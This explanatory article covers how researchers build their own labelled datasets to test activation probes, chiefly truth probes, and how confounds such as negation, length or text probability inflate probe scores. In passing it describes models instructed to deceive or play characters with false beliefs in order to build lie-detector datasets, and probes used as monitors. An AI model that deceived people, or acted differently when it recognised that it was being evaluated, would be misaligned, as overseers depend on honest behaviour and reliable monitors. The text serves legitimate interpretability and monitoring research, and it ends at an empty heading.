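# Self-constructed datasets for evaluating interpretability probes

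## What is a probe, and why do researchers build their own datasets to test it?

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text, such as whether a statement is true, from the internal state of a neural network that has processed the text. Researchers first used probes to find out what information a network carries. More recently they have used them to monitor language models in use, since a probe adds almost no computation to what the model already does. Both uses require labelled examples, some for training and some for testing, and very often the people who train the probe also write, generate or label those examples. Such a self-constructed dataset may contain a confound, which is a feature, such as length or word choice, that correlates with the label but isn't the property the probe is meant to predict. The probe can then score well by relying on the confound.

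A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a vector for each token, called an activation, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The researcher collects activations and uses them to train a probe, which learns to predict a label for the concept, the property the researcher wants to detect. The model's own weights stay fixed. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number in the vector by a weight, add up the results and use the sum to predict the label.

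### One probe, from sentences to a score

Belinkov's 2021 critical review, *Probing Classifiers*, gives each part of a probing experiment a symbol. The original model f, trained on an original dataset D_O, maps an input x to an output y. Its activations at layer l are f_l(x). A probing classifier g maps f_l(x) to a property z, and is trained and tested on a probing dataset D_P, which lists inputs x with their labels z. The resulting performance is written PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P). This score depends on all four terms, so changing the probe, the model, the original data or the probing data can change it. Belinkov also noted that the effect of the probing dataset's size and composition had received little study.

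In *The Geometry of Truth*, for example, Marks and Tegmark (2023) asked whether the LLaMA-2 language models represent truth as a direction in their activations. For one of their datasets, they took a public list of world cities and kept those with more than 500,000 inhabitants and a name no other listed city shares. They then filled in the template "The city of [city] is in [country]" twice for each city, once with the right country and once with a wrong one. The statement "The city of Baghdad is in China" is labeled false.

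They then ran each statement through the model and stored one vector per statement, the activation over the closing full stop (at layer 15 for the 13-billion-parameter model). They chose that position because of an earlier experiment in which they swapped activations between a prompt with a true statement and a prompt with a false one. A swap near the end of the statement shifted the model's "TRUE" or "FALSE" answer.

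Marks and Tegmark trained the probe on a random 80 per cent of the vectors and tested it on the other 20 per cent. Logistic regression, the standard method, fits weights w so that σ(w·v) is near 1 when v is the vector of a true statement and near 0 when it is the vector of a false one, where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. They also tried a method that needs no fitting, in which w is the average vector of the true statements minus the average vector of the false ones. On the larger models, it did about as well as logistic regression.

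They also ran transfer tests, trying probes on datasets built differently from the ones used to train them. In the two larger models, probes trained on comparisons of numbers ("x is larger than y", "x is smaller than y") correctly classified more than 95 per cent of statements about Spanish vocabulary.

That last figure is an accuracy, the share of test items on which the probe's label matches the dataset's. If half the items are true, guessing gets 50 per cent. Accuracy depends on a threshold, the score above which the probe's answer counts as "true". AUROC, the other common measure, doesn't need a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means guessing, and 0 means that every negative example scores above every positive one. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.6 and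 0.4, and three false ones score 0.45, 0.2 and 0.1. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. With a threshold of 0.5, the accuracy is five out of six. If every score is halved, the AUROC stays at 0.89, but the accuracy drops to 50 per cent because every score is now below the threshold. Scores often shift like this between datasets, which is one reason to prefer AUROC in transfer tests.

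A high AUROC can make a monitor look better than it is, though. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained probes to flag conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. Their chosen probe design averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on the development data. But when they set the threshold to flag only 1 per cent of harmless conversations, their best probe caught 43 per cent of the high-stakes ones.

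### Why authors make their own data

Belinkov listed as a limit of probing that researchers must name the property in advance, which makes them depend on existing annotated datasets, many of which are in English and cover a narrow range of properties. Researchers can avoid this limit by making their own datasets. McKenzie and colleagues, for example, had to supply the labels for "high-stakes" because the category, as they defined it, was new. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, notes that labelled conversations are scarce for the concepts most worth monitoring. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, plan for a future with thousands of examples of a model behaving well and perhaps one to three verified examples of it misbehaving.

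Researchers also build their own datasets to control for patterns that naturally occurring text doesn't balance. Within each of their template datasets, Marks and Tegmark held wording and topic fixed, so that true and false statements differ in little else. They drew the wrong countries at the same rates as the right ones, because otherwise a sentence ending in "China" would have been true more often than not. For statements of the form "It is the case both that A and that B", they made each half true independently with probability 1/√2 (about 0.71), so that half of the combined statements are true and the truth of A carries no information about the truth of B. Similarly, in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) designed ten tasks about simple linguistic features of sentences because the tasks then in use were too complex to show what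 information a sentence vector held.

If a truth probe fails on an obscure fact, the probe may be at fault, or the model may never have learned the fact. Marks and Tegmark therefore kept to simple statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Tyagi and Heimersheim addressed the same problem by filtering Enron-Spam, a public collection of emails. They asked the model whether each email was spam and kept only those where it leaned towards the right answer.

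Some concepts concern the model's own behavior, so researchers can't test probes for them on text written by other people. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) studied models that play a character with false beliefs. Earlier work had put the false statements in the user's message, which leaves it unclear whether the model would make them itself. The team therefore had three models write a total of 8,916 answers.

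### Four ways of building a dataset

Filling a template from a table is the easiest method, and the table determines each sentence's label. For example, a template can produce the false sentence "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'." Someone still has to check the data, so Marks, who speaks Spanish, went through the vocabulary set by hand and deleted words with more than one good translation. The drawback of templates is that every sentence in the set has the same structure.

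A language model can write the examples instead. McKenzie and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate a training set of high-stakes and low-stakes texts. One low-stakes item includes the line "can we stop this pointless debate about where to have dinner". Direct requests produced texts that relied on particular words to signal the stakes, so they asked first for situations and then for messages in varied tones, lengths and languages to fit each one. GPT-4o also rated the stakes of each text from 1 to 10, and they discarded texts that scored 4 to 7 or whose rating had low confidence. Finally, they used a classifier based only on which words occur to remove texts that words like "minor" or "trivial" gave away. Tyagi and Heimersheim used a smaller model to generate more spam emails from a handful of real ones. Doubling the number this way helped their best probes about as much as doubling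 the real emails would have. At ten or twenty times the original number, performance fell, probably because the probes began to learn the generator's style.

To study a behaviour, researchers prompt the model to produce it. For example, they tell the model "You are a staunch flat-earther" and then ask whether the Earth is a round globe. Von Klinski and colleagues wrote 15 such characters, with about 100 questions each, and paired every in-character answer with the same model's answer as an ordinary assistant. One of the three models, Llama 3.3 70B, also judged all the answers, including its own. It kept only the pairs in which the assistant was right and the character clearly wrong, and the first author reviewed those. Researchers make many deception datasets in the same way, by instructing a model to deceive.

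The remaining option is to rewrite or relabel existing data. For example, a researcher might take a medical transcript from a public collection and label it high- or low-stakes. McKenzie and colleagues relabelled six public datasets to test the probe they had trained on generated text. GPT-4o assigned the labels, and the researchers checked a sample by hand and trimmed each dataset until half of it was high-stakes. Rewriting can be as simple as inserting "not" into every statement about cities, as Marks and Tegmark did for another of their datasets.

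### Established benchmarks and mixed suites

An established benchmark is a public dataset that other people made before the study and that several groups already use. Many papers combine self-constructed datasets with established benchmarks or datasets adapted from earlier work. Marks and Tegmark used eight sets of their own template statements and three sets adapted from others, including one about companies from Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 study of truth probes. They added a twelfth set, made up of nonfactual text, as a control.

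The line between self-constructed and existing datasets is not always clear, because researchers can reuse a dataset's texts, labels or selection of items without reusing all three. The six test sets of McKenzie and colleagues pair existing texts with new labels. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept the texts and labels of Enron-Spam but chose which emails to include. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reuses only prompts, taking 100 from each of eight existing benchmarks. A model wrote reasoning on those prompts and a judge model labelled that reasoning, so everything the probes learn from is new. When a familiar benchmark appears in a table, readers should check which of its parts were reused.

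Researchers also reuse datasets that others made for earlier papers. Marks and Tegmark built city and vocabulary sets for one paper, and three years later *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) follows them in fitting truth probes on 400 statements from each of four sets, including cities and vocabulary. Von Klinski and colleagues train their replication of earlier truth probes on the same two topics, and their own new probe on those two plus the symbols of chemical elements. Checkervarty reuses four of the relabelled test sets of McKenzie and colleagues, about a year after they appeared, alongside ten sets for two other concepts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) compares probe designs on datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues gathered for a 2025 paper. Reuse lets researchers compare results across papers, but because the items stay the same, any flaw in their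 template remains.

### How many examples are enough?

Researchers who build their own datasets choose very different sizes. In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) observed that many probing papers use "their own datasets with varying sizes", and found sizes from hundreds of items to more than 100,000 in common suites. Sizes still vary widely in *Latent Undertow* (2026), which uses 29 datasets with 168,440 items in total, including one with 114 items and another with 25.

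Zhu and colleagues proposed a way to estimate the size needed to tell two probing set-ups apart, say the same probe on two different models. The researcher collects a small pilot dataset, runs both set-ups and notes their scores, R₁ and R₂. If each score lies within half the gap of its true value, the ranking is safe. So half the gap, ε = |R₁ − R₂|/2, goes into a generalization bound, a theorem that limits how far the best classifier on n training examples can fall short of the best possible one. Solved for n, with accuracy as the score, their bound reads

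n = 2 · ln(2|F|/δ) / ε²

where |F| is the number of classifiers the probe could be and δ is the accepted chance of error, which they set at one in a hundred million. Because ε enters squared, halving the gap quadruples the data. They then checked the advice by simulation, asking whether a test set of a given size had a statistical power of at least 0.8, that is, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference.

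They tried this on tasks from SentEval, a standard suite with sentence tasks like those Conneau and colleagues had introduced. BERT and GloVe are two older ways of turning text into vectors.

| Comparison | Gap between scores, across pilot sizes | Recommended training examples | Training examples at which power sufficed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT against a deliberately damaged BERT | 0.088 to 0.149 | 17,331 to 49,647 | 1,024 |
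| BERT against GloVe | 0.009 to 0.049 | 158,315 to 4,600,037 | 16,384 |
| Linear probe against a small neural network, both on BERT | 0.007 to 0.022 | 801,472 to 7,757,460 | not reached at about 65,600 |

The recommendations are cautious but unstable. For BERT against GloVe, the recommended number of examples varies almost thirtyfold depending on the pilot, as Zhu and colleagues concede. In the bottom row, they conclude that there is no detectable difference between the probes, which makes a recommendation of millions of examples meaningless. There is also a problem with |F|, which Zhu and colleagues set to 2³² times the number of weights, even though 769 weights with 2³² possible values each allow (2³²)⁷⁶⁹ combinations. With that count, the recommendation for the smallest pilot in the top row rises from 22,263 examples to about 7.9 million. The simulations are more reliable than the formula,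 which is best treated as a rule of thumb.

The number of examples also doesn't show whether a dataset covers enough kinds of conversation. Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 generated conversations at a time. The probes reached half of their achievable improvement with a median of 22 examples for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies, but needed 164 for replies that follow the user's instruction. Within any one kind of conversation, the instruction concept was no harder to learn, and about 11 examples were enough. But training on one kind, such as unjustified refusals, helped the probe little with another, such as replies that contradict their source, so adding more examples of one kind would not have made up for leaving out the others.

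Zhu and colleagues distinguish reliability (whether repeating the test gives the same result) from validity (whether the test measures what its makers intend). A larger dataset helps with reliability. But if the false statements in a dataset are all shorter than the true ones, adding ten thousand more with the same flaw will only make the misleading score more repeatable.

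## How does a confound raise a probe's score?

Some confounds are either present or absent, such as whether a text is longer than 50 words. If the label is either positive or negative, the agreement rate, a, is the share of examples in which the confound is present and the label is positive, or the confound is absent and the label is negative. A probe that ignores the concept and answers "positive" when the confound is present and "negative" when it is absent is right on exactly those examples, so its accuracy is a. On another test set with agreement rate b, the same probe's accuracy is b.

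A confound such as text length is useless to a probe only when a, the accuracy of labeling long texts positive, is 0.5. If a is lower, training reverses the rule to label short texts positive, and the probe scores 1 − a.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher has 500 positive and 500 negative texts, and 450 of the positives but only 50 of the negatives are long. A probe that uses only length can score 90 per cent by labelling long texts positive and short texts negative, since this is correct for 450 texts in each class. If a second probe detects the concept itself but is right on only 70 per cent of texts, whatever their length, a researcher choosing by score would pick the first probe.

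The researcher then builds a decorrelated test set, in which half of the 500 positives and half of the 500 negatives are long. Length now matches the label in half the texts, and the ranking reverses.

| Test set | Texts where length matches the label | Texts where it doesn't | Probe reading length | Probe reading the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 900 | 100 | 90% | 70% |
| Decorrelated | 500 | 500 | 50% | 70% |
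| Correlation reversed | 100 | 900 | 10% | 70% |

The bottom row matters for transfer tests because a probe that scores well below chance on a new dataset has usually detected a real feature of the activations whose correlation with the label is reversed in that dataset.

Switching from accuracy to AUROC doesn't help. When a random positive text from the original test set is paired with a random negative one, the positive is long and the negative short in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of pairs. Another 18 per cent are ties, which count half, so the length probe's AUROC is 0.90.

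Real activations usually contain both signals, and training then has to weigh them. Suppose a text is long but the concept signal points to "negative", and suppose the two signals err independently. The odds that the text is positive are 0.9 × 0.3 to 0.1 × 0.7, or nearly four to one. The most accurate rule follows length every time the signals conflict, so a probe trained for accuracy on this data gains nothing by using the concept at all. When the signals are graded, the best probe mixes them. If it is right on a share p of the texts where the confound matches the label and on a share q of the others, then

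score = a·p + (1 − a)·q

The length probe has p = 1 and q = 0, and the concept probe has p = q = 0.7. A mixed probe with p = 0.95 and q = 0.35 would score 89 per cent on the original set and 65 per cent on the decorrelated one. The original score depends mostly on p, so a low q is easy to miss.

### Why a random split doesn't reveal the problem

The usual precaution is to set aside a random part of the data for testing, as Marks and Tegmark did. This catches a probe that has only memorized its training examples, but not a confound, because two random parts of one pool have the same agreement rate apart from sampling noise. In the example, a random test set of 200 texts would have an agreement rate of 90 per cent, give or take about two points. The length probe would score 90 per cent in training and about the same in testing, so the researcher would see no worrying gap. Cross-validation,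 which repeats the split several times and averages the results, only measures the same 90 per cent more precisely.

Splitting a dataset at random can also inflate a probe's score in a separate way. Suppose a researcher invents 100 scenarios, half of them deceptive, and a language model writes ten versions of each. If the researcher splits the 1,000 texts at random, 80 to 20, the chance that a given test text has none of its nine other versions in the training set is about one in two million. The probe can then learn to recognize each scenario by its names and setting and attach the right label to it. Activations have enough dimensions for even a linear probe to fit 100 scenarios separately. Such a probe could approach 100 per cent accuracy without detecting deception, and without any single feature tracking the label across the whole dataset. If the researcher instead kept all ten versions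 of each scenario on the same side of the split, the probe's accuracy would fall to chance.

Entities shared between the training and test data also raise a probe's score when each entity always has the same label. Marks and Tegmark's city dataset avoids this because every city appears in both a true and a false sentence.

Siblings also make a test set smaller than it looks. If the texts come in groups of m, and r is the correlation between the probe's successes on two texts of the same group, then n texts carry about as much information as

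n / (1 + (m − 1)·r)

independent ones. Take a test set of 200 texts from 20 whole scenarios. With r = 0.5, it is worth about 36 independent texts, and with r = 1 it is worth 20. For a probe that is right 70 per cent of the time, the standard error rises from about 3 points to between 8 and 10, so a ten-point lead over a rival probe may be noise. Formulas for dataset size, including the one Zhu and colleagues used, assume independent examples, so the n that goes into them should be closer to the number of scenarios than to the number of texts.

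### Probes use confounds they don't need

In the worked example, training favors using length because length predicts the label better than the concept signal does. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can use a confound even when the concept is easy to read. They were studying methods that use a probe to find a concept in a model's activations, such as the gender of a text's author, and then delete it.

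Their central lemma makes four main assumptions, the first two of which are as favourable to the probe as possible:

- The activations are frozen and divide cleanly into two blocks of numbers. One block, z_p, depends on the concept and the other, z_m, depends on a different feature.
- A linear rule that uses z_p alone classifies every training example correctly, so z_m can't add any accuracy.
- Training maximizes the margin, which is the distance from the probe's decision boundary to the nearest example.
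- A linear rule on z_m also gives the right label for the examples nearest to the boundary of the clean probe, the one that uses only z_p. For the rest of the data, z_m may be uninformative.

Under these conditions, the trained probe has the form w_p·z_p + w_m·z_m with nonzero w_m, so it uses z_m even though z_p alone would suffice.

A small invented dataset shows how a confound can widen a probe's margin. Each activation has two numbers, the first for the concept and the second for the confound. The positive examples are (1, 0.5) and (3, −0.5), and the negative ones are their mirror images, (−1, −0.5) and (−3, 0.5). The clean probe uses only the first number and classifies all four correctly, with a margin of 1. If the probe is tilted towards the confound by an angle θ, the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples becomes cos θ + 0.5·sin θ. For a small tilt, cos θ hardly drops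 while sin θ grows in proportion to θ, so the margin widens. It peaks at about 1.12, where the confound has half the weight of the concept. The other two examples move closer to the boundary but are still farther from it than the nearest two.

In this dataset the confound agrees with the label in two of the four examples, and this agreement rate of 0.5 suggests that it should be useless to the probe. The probe uses it anyway because the two examples where it agrees determine the margin. Balancing a confound across a whole training set therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe will ignore it.

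The lemma doesn't determine how large w_m is, and a small weight may do little harm. The tilted probe in the example still classifies all four points correctly, but it misclassifies a new positive example such as (0.5, −2), where the concept is weak and the confound is strong and points the other way. The margin assumption is also an idealization. Logistic regression approaches the maximum-margin solution only if the classes are linearly separable and training continues indefinitely without regularization (a penalty on large weights). Separable data is common, however, when activations have more dimensions than there are examples.

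Kumar and colleagues therefore ran experiments in which these assumptions needn't hold. In the simplest, they generated 1,000 "sentences" by drawing ten words at random from a list of either number words ("fifteen", "hundred") or other words ("cloud", "pencil"). They lengthened some by adding the word "pad" ten times. The concept for the probe was length, and the correlated feature was the presence of number words. They could set the agreement rate, κ, anywhere from 0.5 to 1 by changing how many sentences of each combination they included.

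They first trained a small network to detect number words, using only sentences with the same value for length so that representing length would not help with the task. Then they trained a probe to predict length from the network's activations. With κ at 0.5, the probe correctly scored about 50 per cent, since the activations held no usable information about length. The score rose with κ because the probe was predicting length from number words. A researcher with only the κ = 0.9 dataset would have concluded that the network represents length.

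The same happened with real text. MultiNLI is a public dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence contradicts the first, and its contradictions tend to contain words like "no" and "never". Kumar and colleagues trained the language model RoBERTa to detect contradictions on pairs without such words, then probed it for whether such words were present. The probe again scored at chance when κ = 0.5, and its score rose with κ. In another setting the activations did contain the concept, and the probe scored about 94.5 per cent without any correlation. Its score still rose with κ, so a confound can also exaggerate a finding that is largely correct.

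To measure how far a probe depends on a confound, they compare its accuracy on the examples where confound and label disagree (q in the formula above) with a clean probe's accuracy on the same examples, q*. The spuriousness score, |1 − q/q*|, is 0 for a probe that does as well as the clean one on these examples and 1 for a probe that gets them all wrong. They train the clean probe on examples that all have the same value of the other feature. In these probing experiments the score rose with κ, including when the concept was present.

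Deleting the probe's direction gives further evidence. One removal method repeatedly trains a probe for the concept and projects the activations so that the probe no longer works. If the probes detected only the concept, this should not affect a classifier that never used the concept. On MultiNLI, however, the contradiction classifier performed at chance after removal at every κ except 0.5, so the probes' directions must have contained much of the information it needed to detect contradictions.

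### Concept probes trained without the concept

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) asked how much a probe can gain from correlations that ordinary data already contains, rather than ones set by the researchers, as in the experiments above. They probed ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, for 148 kinds of object, such as horse, car and building, using a public dataset that marks where each object appears. For each kind of object, they trained a standard linear probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without it, then tested it on 100 of each.

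They then trained a second probe using only images that didn't contain the object. With horses, for example, they ran the first probe on further images without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly classified as containing one. They labelled these false positives "horse" and trained the new probe to distinguish them from ordinary images without horses.

On the same test images, the standard probes averaged 81 per cent and the false-positive probes 74 per cent, where guessing gives 50. The two probes for a concept also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones 0). For comparison, the probes for "sink" and "toilet", two objects found in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

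The accuracy figure is stronger evidence than the similarity, which is partly built in. The first probe chose the second one's positive examples, so any quirk of the first, including noise from training on 100 images, will tend to reappear in the second. A horse probe may also misclassify an image of a cow because the cow is shaped somewhat like a horse, rather than because of the grass around it. It would therefore be wrong to attribute 24 of the standard probes' 31 points above guessing to background. But a probe trained without any examples of its concept can score 74 per cent here, so a score of 75 per cent from a standard probe would be weak evidence that it had found the concept.

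Visualizations help show what the probes responded to. The images that most strongly activated the "car" probe were street scenes with roads, vegetation and buildings. The "building" probe often relied on the upper corners of the picture, possibly because sky there indicates an outdoor photograph. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues instead trained a "car" probe to match the object's outline, it responded to shiny metal parts. Both "car" probes used the same model, so the difference came from how the researchers posed the task.

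### How strong does the correlation have to be?

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, reached a more reassuring result for probes. They generated 382,459 training sentences from a grammar with random choices and labelled each for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). One example is "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings." They could control how often two values, such as positive sentiment and the science domain, occurred together. Their 1,007 test sentences had no such correlation, so a probe that relied on the confound would score lower on them.

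Mueller and colleagues trained logistic regression probes on the middle layers of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and measured how well each probe's output correlated with the true labels on the test set. They also tested several kinds of sparse autoencoder, a network that learns without labels to rewrite activations as a long list of features, few of them active at once. The probes did best by a wide margin as long as the correlation between concept and confound in the training data stayed below 0.9. Their results held steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and got worse beyond it. When the researchers repeated the experiment with past tense and passive voice, the probes' performance dropped sharply once the correlation reached 0.9. For the autoencoders, they list no training runs between 0.5 and 0.9, so it is hard to say where in that range a decline begins. One type of autoencoder,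 trained on differences between pairs of sentences, performed steadily even when the correlation was complete, though its scores were lower than those the probes had reached. They conclude that, with a suitable method, researchers may not need to worry about a confound unless its correlation with the concept is nearly complete.

These correlations are on a different scale from agreement rates. For two yes-or-no features that each divide the data in half, the correlation is 2a − 1, where a is the agreement rate. A correlation of 0.5 therefore corresponds to an agreement rate of 75 per cent, and 0.9 to a rate of 95 per cent. The confound in the worked example, with an agreement rate of 90 per cent, has a correlation of 0.8, which is in the range where the probes had begun to perform worse.

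How these results fit with those of Kumar and colleagues depends largely on how readable the concept is. Without correlations in the training data, the probes of Mueller and colleagues identified their concepts almost perfectly and did no better than chance on all the others. Such a probe gains little from a confound, and a large training set with many exceptions to the correlation penalizes it for relying on one. The lemma is consistent with this because the weight it guarantees may be tiny. In the length experiment, the activations didn't contain the concept, so the probe could only use the confound. Researchers who build a dataset for deception or for high-stakes requests don't know in advance which case applies. They are also likely to have hundreds of examples rather than hundreds of thousands, and their concept is less clear-cut than the past tense.

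Even when a feature tracks one concept closely, it may have wider effects inside the model. Mueller and colleagues took the autoencoder feature that best matched each concept, raised its activation, and used further probes on the last layer to see which concepts changed. On average, the effect on the intended concept was between 0.25 and 0.84 times the combined effect on unrelated ones, depending on the model and the autoencoder. They found this at training correlations of both 0.1 and 0.9. They tested autoencoder features rather than probe directions, but the result is a reason not to treat a good classification score as proof that a direction is specific to one concept.

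### What a good score within one dataset proves

The reassuring result also came from a test set without the confound. When a researcher splits a self-constructed dataset at random, the test set contains the correlation too, so the score of a probe that had switched from the concept to the confound would not drop and might even rise.

Such a score still allows a limited conclusion if the researcher knows the agreement rate. Since p can't exceed 1, the formula score = a·p + (1 − a)·q implies

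q ≥ (score − a) / (1 − a)

If a confound agrees with the label on 90 per cent of examples, a probe that scores 90 per cent can be wrong on every example where the two disagree. A probe that scores 95 per cent must be right on at least half of those examples, and one that scores 99 per cent on at least nine in ten. If their accuracy on each kind of example stays the same, the three probes would score at least 50, 75 and 95 per cent on a decorrelated test set, where the confound agrees with the label only half the time. The baseline for a probe within a dataset is therefore the agreement rate of the dataset's confounds, not the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

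Researchers rarely know this number. They can count long texts, but confounds they haven't thought of also contribute, and weak ones add up. Three independent features that each agree with the label 75 per cent of the time reach 84 per cent by majority vote, and five reach 90 per cent, but a researcher who checked them one at a time would find nothing above 75 per cent. A text-only baseline, which is a classifier trained on the words without the activations, gives a rough estimate of the accuracy such features can reach together. A crossed design, which has equal numbers of every combination of label and confound, removes the correlation for any confound the researcher can name.

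## What did datasets of true and false statements turn out to measure?

Researchers found the confounds in truth probes one at a time, mostly by changing some feature of a single 2023 collection of statements and testing again.

### False statements by random substitution

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, expected a language model to track whether a sentence is true, because this helps it predict what comes next. For example, the text after "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to correct a misconception. To test this, they needed simple statements on several unrelated topics, with clear true or false labels.

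For five topics (cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals and companies), the researchers started from a table with a row for each item and a column for each property. They made true statements by combining an item with its own property, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". They made false ones, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34", by taking the property from a randomly chosen row, and drew again if the value matched the true one. For the sixth topic, scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and then for the opposite of each. Two people checked these statements, and the researchers removed 48 that at least one of them questioned. The collection has 6,084 statements.

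Their probe is a small neural network with three hidden layers rather than a linear probe. They trained it on five topics, tested it on the sixth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every topic. A probe tested this way gains nothing from memorizing which cities are in which countries or from a quirk of one topic's template. With Llama 2-7b, a model from 2023, accuracy at the best layer averaged 83 per cent, ranging from 69 per cent on chemical elements to 92 per cent on cities. With the older OPT-6.7b, it averaged 71 per cent.

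Azaria and Mitchell also trained the same kind of network on sentence vectors from BERT, and it averaged only 54 per cent accuracy. This test is close to a text-only baseline, and its result suggests that wording cues that carry over between topics are weak, or at least hard to find without a larger model's knowledge.

Testing a probe on a topic left out of its training can't expose a confound that all the topics share. Almost all the statements are affirmative, and in five topics the false ones come from random substitution, which usually pairs a subject with a property rarely associated with it, as in "The hyena has a freshwater habitat". A probe that detects whether a subject and a property usually go together would therefore do well on every topic, including the one left out.

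Azaria and Mitchell considered a related possibility, that their probe picks up the probability the model assigns to a sentence. OPT-6.7b gave "Humans don't need water" about 400,000 times the probability of a longer true sentence about water being essential, yet the probe scored the false sentence 0.03 and the true one 0.90. So the probe wasn't using the raw probability of the whole sentence, which falls with every extra word. It could still have used something more specific, such as how well the end of a sentence fits its beginning. Only two of the extra statements used for this comparison contain a negation, and both are false, so a probe that gave negated sentences low scores would have scored both correctly.

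### Inserting "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the probes on Meta's first-generation LLaMA 30b. Then they negated some of the scientific facts and the statements about companies, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements are true. In the table, "affirmative training" means training on the other topics' affirmative statements. "Extended training" adds the affirmative statements from the tested topic and the negated statements from the other negated topic.

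| Test set | Training | Last layer | Layer 56 | Layer 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Affirmative | 83% | 82% | 81% |
| Negated facts | Affirmative | 41% | 37% | 37% |
| Negated facts | Extended | 53% | 57% | 60% |
| Companies | Affirmative | 72% | 77% | 74% |
| Negated companies | Affirmative | 56% | 46% | 43% |
| Negated companies | Extended | 57% | 63% | 60% |

A probe that labelled every negated sentence false would score about 50 per cent. A probe that ignored "not" would get a negated sentence wrong whenever it had got the affirmative version right, so it would score about 18 per cent on the negated facts and 25 per cent on the negated companies. For probes trained on affirmative sentences, all but one of the actual scores lie between these figures and 50 per cent. The probes therefore responded to the negation to some extent, but their labels often depended on whether the sentence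 would be true without it.

The results after extended training are perhaps more damaging. Probes trained on the affirmative version of every test statement, along with hundreds of negated statements on another topic, still did only slightly better than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in slightly more general cases.

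They granted that training on more negations would probably help. Their deeper objection is that researchers can only use statements they can label with confidence. Among such statements, the true ones are almost exactly the ones that are "true and easily verified online", "commonly believed" or "accepted by the scientific community", so a probe that detected any of these properties instead of truth would still score well. Contested statements could separate these properties from truth, but their labels would be open to dispute. Even the existing dataset of scientific facts includes the claim that humans have five senses, which isn't clearly true.

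Training without labels didn't avoid the problem. Contrast-consistent search, a method from 2022, trains a probe p on pairs made up of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and minimizes

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term of the loss is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. A probe that detects truth would satisfy both, since exactly one statement in each pair is true, but so would a probe that detects the word "not". When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on the facts and companies datasets, the loss was low but accuracy was only 50 to 57 per cent. In the last layer, the probe gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, although about half of each were true, even though Levinstein and Herrmann had subtracted each group's average activation to try to hide the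 grammatical difference.

### Separating truth from probable text

Marks and Tegmark built their datasets partly in response to this criticism. They found that the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it was 0.85 for the city statements and 0.95 for the Spanish translations. Within either dataset, a probe that detects probable text could therefore be mistaken for a truth probe. The correlations for the negated versions were −0.63 and −0.89, because the model still assigns "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in".

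These figures don't convert directly into agreement rates because log probability is graded. But if the log probabilities of true and of false statements follow bell curves of the same width, classifying statements as true when they are probable, with the best threshold for each dataset, would be right for about 95 per cent of the city statements and nearly all the translations. It would be right for only about 21 per cent of the negated city statements and about 3 per cent of the negated translations. A probe that does well on both versions of a dataset must therefore use something other than probability.

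A further control used 10,000 passages of ordinary text generated by LLaMA-13B, each ending with either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. The labels in this "likely" dataset record only which ending each passage has. Probes trained on it were accurate on the translations but fell below chance on some other datasets, especially those where probable statements tend to be false. So the model's activations contain information about probability, and a test on affirmative translations alone can't distinguish a probe for probability from a probe for truth.

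Marks and Tegmark looked for other confounds by plotting activations along the two directions in which the activations varied most. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated along one direction, and those of the form "x is smaller than y" along the opposite one. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both kinds separated along the same direction. A similar change took place across the layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, where city statements and their negations separated in opposite directions in early layers, at right angles somewhat later, and in the same direction later still.

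They explain this with two features: truth itself and another that might be close association, as between Beijing and China. Association correlates positively with truth in affirmative statements and negatively in negated ones. Training on both kinds of statement makes association less useful to the probe, much as a decorrelated dataset would. Probes trained on "larger" and "smaller" statements together also generalized better than probes trained on "larger" alone, even to sentences about cities and vocabulary, which had no wording in common with the training statements.

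### Changing the model's answer

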